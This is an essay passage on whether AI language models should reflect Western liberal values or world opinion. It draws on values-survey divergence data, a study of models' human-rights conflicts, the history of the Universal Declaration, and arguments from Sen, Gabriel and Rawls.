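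The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that tolerance and liberty have roots outside the West. The Indian emperor Ashoka called for religious tolerance in the third century BC, and the Mughal emperor Akbar did so in the 1590s, while the Catholic Church was still trying people for heresy. The West has authoritarian traditions too, including Plato's. Sen also found little evidence that authoritarian rule generally makes economies grow faster.

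Sen shows that liberal ideas aren't foreign to Asia, but Ashoka's edicts don't show what most Asians believe. The surveys are better evidence of that, and they show no single set of Asian values. Most Indonesians disapprove of homosexuality, while most Japanese do not. Chinese adults choose obedience as a quality for children less often than Americans do.

### Decolonial criticism of AI

*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, argues that colonial patterns of power have outlasted the empires, and that AI companies repeat them when they hire poorly paid workers in poorer countries to label data, test systems on people with little legal protection, or decide in a few rich cities what counts as ethical. The paper recommends that developers learn from the communities their systems affect instead of bringing them ready-made rules.

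This argument is about who makes the decisions, so a company could not answer it just by changing its model's opinions. If engineers in California made a model condemn gambling because a survey showed that most people do, the engineers would still be making the decision. The survey's respondents would not have agreed to this use of their answers and would have no way to object.

It is also hard to tell which values colonialism imposed. India's former ban on gay sex came from a penal code the British introduced in 1860. Conservatives can reply that Indians have since adopted disapproval of gay sex as their own view. If that reply works, Indians who support same-sex marriage can also call their view their own, wherever it came from.

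Schooling raises a similar problem. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes a study by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70 percent of the countries, more educated people had values significantly closer to Americans' than less educated people did. More education did not bring people's values closer to those of China, Russia or India, and higher income and social status did not show the same link with Western values.

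A believer in progress could say that education helps people reason their way to better conclusions. Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems around the world still show their Western origins. The survey can't separate the two explanations, because the same schools teach children to reason and teach them Western ideas. An AI tutor that trained children to argue well and also favored some conclusions over others would create the same uncertainty.

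### Whether values are converging

Huemer's argument implies that societies will become more alike. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions about values that the World Values Survey had asked in all seven waves and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. For each question and wave, they calculated every country's average and then the standard deviation of those averages, which rises when countries move apart.

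Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* found that variation increased by 28 percent overall. The increase was 141 percent for homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for teaching children obedience. Divorce, suicide and abortion were also among the seven questions on which countries diverged most. Most of these questions are about personal freedom, on which the models also lean strongly liberal.

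Australia and Pakistan show how the gap grew, though the two countries joined the survey at different times.

| Question | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children should learn obedience (percent) | 39 | 18 | 32 | 49 |
| Divorce (0 never justifiable, 1 always) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In the first survey of each country, Australians chose obedience slightly more often than Pakistanis did. Some values that people now call Western are therefore recent even in the West.

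Jackson and Medvedev also compared the same 33 countries in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, and found that they were further apart in both later decades than in the 1990s. New countries joining the survey therefore don't explain the divergence. It has slowed, however, with no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s, and on the seven questions with the largest increases it leveled off in the last three waves.

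Countries' values can diverge even as the world becomes more liberal. Suppose three countries' average ratings of divorce rise from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The average rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the standard deviation doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Huemer could say that the less liberal countries are following the same path more slowly. The scale also has an upper limit, so the leading countries can't pull ahead forever.

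Canada and Hong Kong fit this explanation fairly well. Income per person in both roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, to about $50,000. The average rating of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them grew by half, but both became more accepting, with ratings rising by about 50 percent in each.

Other results fit it less well. On the seven most divergent questions, average views in Asia and Africa stayed about the same, while those in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more liberal. Richer European countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but wealth and distinctiveness were not significantly linked in Asia or Africa. Neighboring countries have also become more alike, which suggests that regions may be developing in different directions.

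The study gives each country equal weight, so it doesn't show how the average person's views changed. It also covers only about 40 years, whereas the trends Huemer describes took centuries. It has no question about slavery. His claim that societies have converged is well supported for slavery, but convergence on sexuality and obedience is still only a prediction.

### Less Western models and human rights

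Some people who worry about imperialism still want limits on what a model may say, and human rights are the obvious candidate. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested whether less Western models conflict with human rights more often. They gave World Values Survey questions to five models, all now old. They then used GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM to classify whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional documents. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three classified it as one.

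The second column of the table shows the rank correlation between a country being Western and its people's answers resembling the model's. The other columns show the percentage of answers that violated at least one article.

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
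| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights. That figure is the percentage-point gap between them and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. But GPT-3.5, the most Western model, did practically no better than Qwen, and it did worse than BLOOM under all three regional documents. GPT-4 may just be a better model, or its developers may have trained it more carefully.

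The individual answers don't divide the models neatly either. BLOOM and GPT-3.5 both agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, and Qwen and GPT-3.5 both agreed that men should be the ones to provide for the family.

The judges matched the researchers' own verdicts in 91 percent of a sample of 150 answers, but some of the judges' verdicts are odd. They counted it as a violation when a model answered that officials "fairly often" keep opposition candidates out of elections, though that answer may be a true report of an abuse. Holding an opinion also isn't a violation in the legal sense, and people have a right to think husbands should earn the money.

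The study is therefore weak evidence that making models less Western would make them worse on human rights. The risk still exists on some questions, such as domestic violence. In New Zealand, 91 percent of people say it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23 percent in Tajikistan. A model that imitated Tajik answers would be less clear that this is wrong than most current models probably are.

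### Whether human rights are Western

If the Universal Declaration of Human Rights expresses only Western values, using it to limit how far an AI follows world opinion would repeat the imposition that critics object to. Its history partly supports these critics. The United Nations had 58 members in 1948, and only four were African, because most of the continent was under colonial rule. No country voted against the declaration, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, whose delegate objected to equal rights in marriage and the right to change one's religion.

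Still, people from outside the West helped write the Universal Declaration. Hansa Mehta of India got the drafters to replace "all men" with "all human beings" in the first article. The Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang opposed a Brazilian proposal to mention God, arguing that the text had to suit people of every tradition. Pakistan's foreign minister, Zafrulla Khan, defended the right to change religion as compatible with Islam. Critics can reply that Chang had studied at Columbia and that other drafters also had Western educations, which is relevant given White and Muthukrishna's findings.

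The regional documents are better evidence, because governments wrote them for their own regions. The African Charter of 1981 bans slavery, torture and discrimination against women, but it also gives people duties, including to respect and support their parents. The Arab Charter of 2004 declares women and men equal but refers to Islamic law in doing so. The Southeast Asian declaration of 2012 says countries must consider rights in their regional and national context.

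Governments in three regions therefore kept a common core and changed the provisions around it. This doesn't prove that their people agree, since many of these governments were not democratic. Some may have signed without meaning to comply, and others may have added qualifications to protect themselves rather than their cultures.

Using this core as a limit on majority opinion would stop a model from defending wife-beating or forced marriage, even where surveys found support for them. It would leave most of Pew's questions open. The Universal Declaration gives spouses equal rights in divorce but doesn't address whether divorce is morally acceptable. None of the four documents mentions sexual orientation. United Nations bodies have interpreted other rights as protecting gay people since the 1990s, but many governments reject that interpretation.

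People can accept such a limit without holding liberal views about sex or religion. A conservative Muslim in Stockholm depends on religious freedom because few Swedes share his beliefs. That freedom would not protect him if the majority could cancel it at will.

### Truth, permission and authority

The debate over moral progress and cultural imperialism often conflates three claims: that liberal views are true, that it is acceptable for a company to spread them, and that majority opinion has moral authority. People can accept one and reject the others.

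| Position | Liberal views are true | A company may spread its moral views | Majority opinion has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal campaigner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cautious liberal | Yes | No | No |
| Believer in world majority rule | Only if most people agree | No | Yes |
| Religious conservative | No | No | No |

The cautious liberal can accept Huemer's whole argument and still object to the models' lean. An accountant may be right that there is no God, but she shouldn't try to convert clients to atheism while she does their taxes. A company has a further reason for restraint, because its AI may talk with hundreds of millions of people who can't easily find an alternative.

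The campaigner can answer that newspapers and churches also spread their views, and that silence has effects too, since an assistant that never tells a beaten wife she deserves better helps her husband. Both sides could accept that a company has more freedom to state a moral view when the user asks for it, when the company is open about its position, and when someone's safety is at stake.

Rejecting the liberal lean doesn't give the majority authority either. A Nigerian pastor who bases his view of divorce on scripture would not change it because a new survey found that most people disagreed. In politics, majorities have authority mainly because citizens need a single decision, have an equal vote, can argue beforehand and can change their minds at the next election. A survey of moral opinion meets almost none of these conditions, and a model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer.

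Majority opinion might still be evidence of what is right. The eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. If 1,001 people each have a 51 percent chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time. With 10,001 people, the figure is about 98 percent. But if each person has a 49 percent chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 74 percent of the time with 1,001 people and 98 percent with 10,001. The theorem also requires independent judgments, which is as much a problem for the appeal to world opinion as for Huemer's appeal to convergence.

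### Fair principles amid disagreement

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, suggests in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and that they don't need to find the true morality. He considers three ways to identify such principles.

One is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are his main example. In 1947 the French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that thinkers from opposing traditions could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. A Muslim might oppose torture because God forbids it, and a utilitarian because it causes suffering. The disadvantage is that such a consensus covers few questions. It includes torture but probably not whether a son should give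 up the career he wants.

Another is to combine people's preferences by voting or a similar procedure, which leads back to the problems of counting countries and protecting minorities.

The third is the veil of ignorance, an idea from the American philosopher John Rawls. People choose principles for AI without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be the unhappy wife in Lagos, her husband, their child or her mother would probably not want an assistant that always tells wives to stay, or one that ignores the child. That person might choose an assistant that explains the wife's options, asks about the rest of the family and lets her decide.

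A devout critic can object that this method already favors liberals. He has to set aside his faith before he chooses, though he regards it as the most important thing he knows. The method also treats the wife as a separate person who happens to have a family. He may think that nobody can say what is good for her without knowing whose daughter and whose wife she is.

Rawls took part of this objection seriously. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal countries should respect nonliberal ones that consult their people, don't attack others, and protect a short list of basic rights. By analogy, an AI company could let a religious school's assistant teach that divorce is wrong, but not let it hide from a pupil's mother that the law allows her to leave a violent husband.
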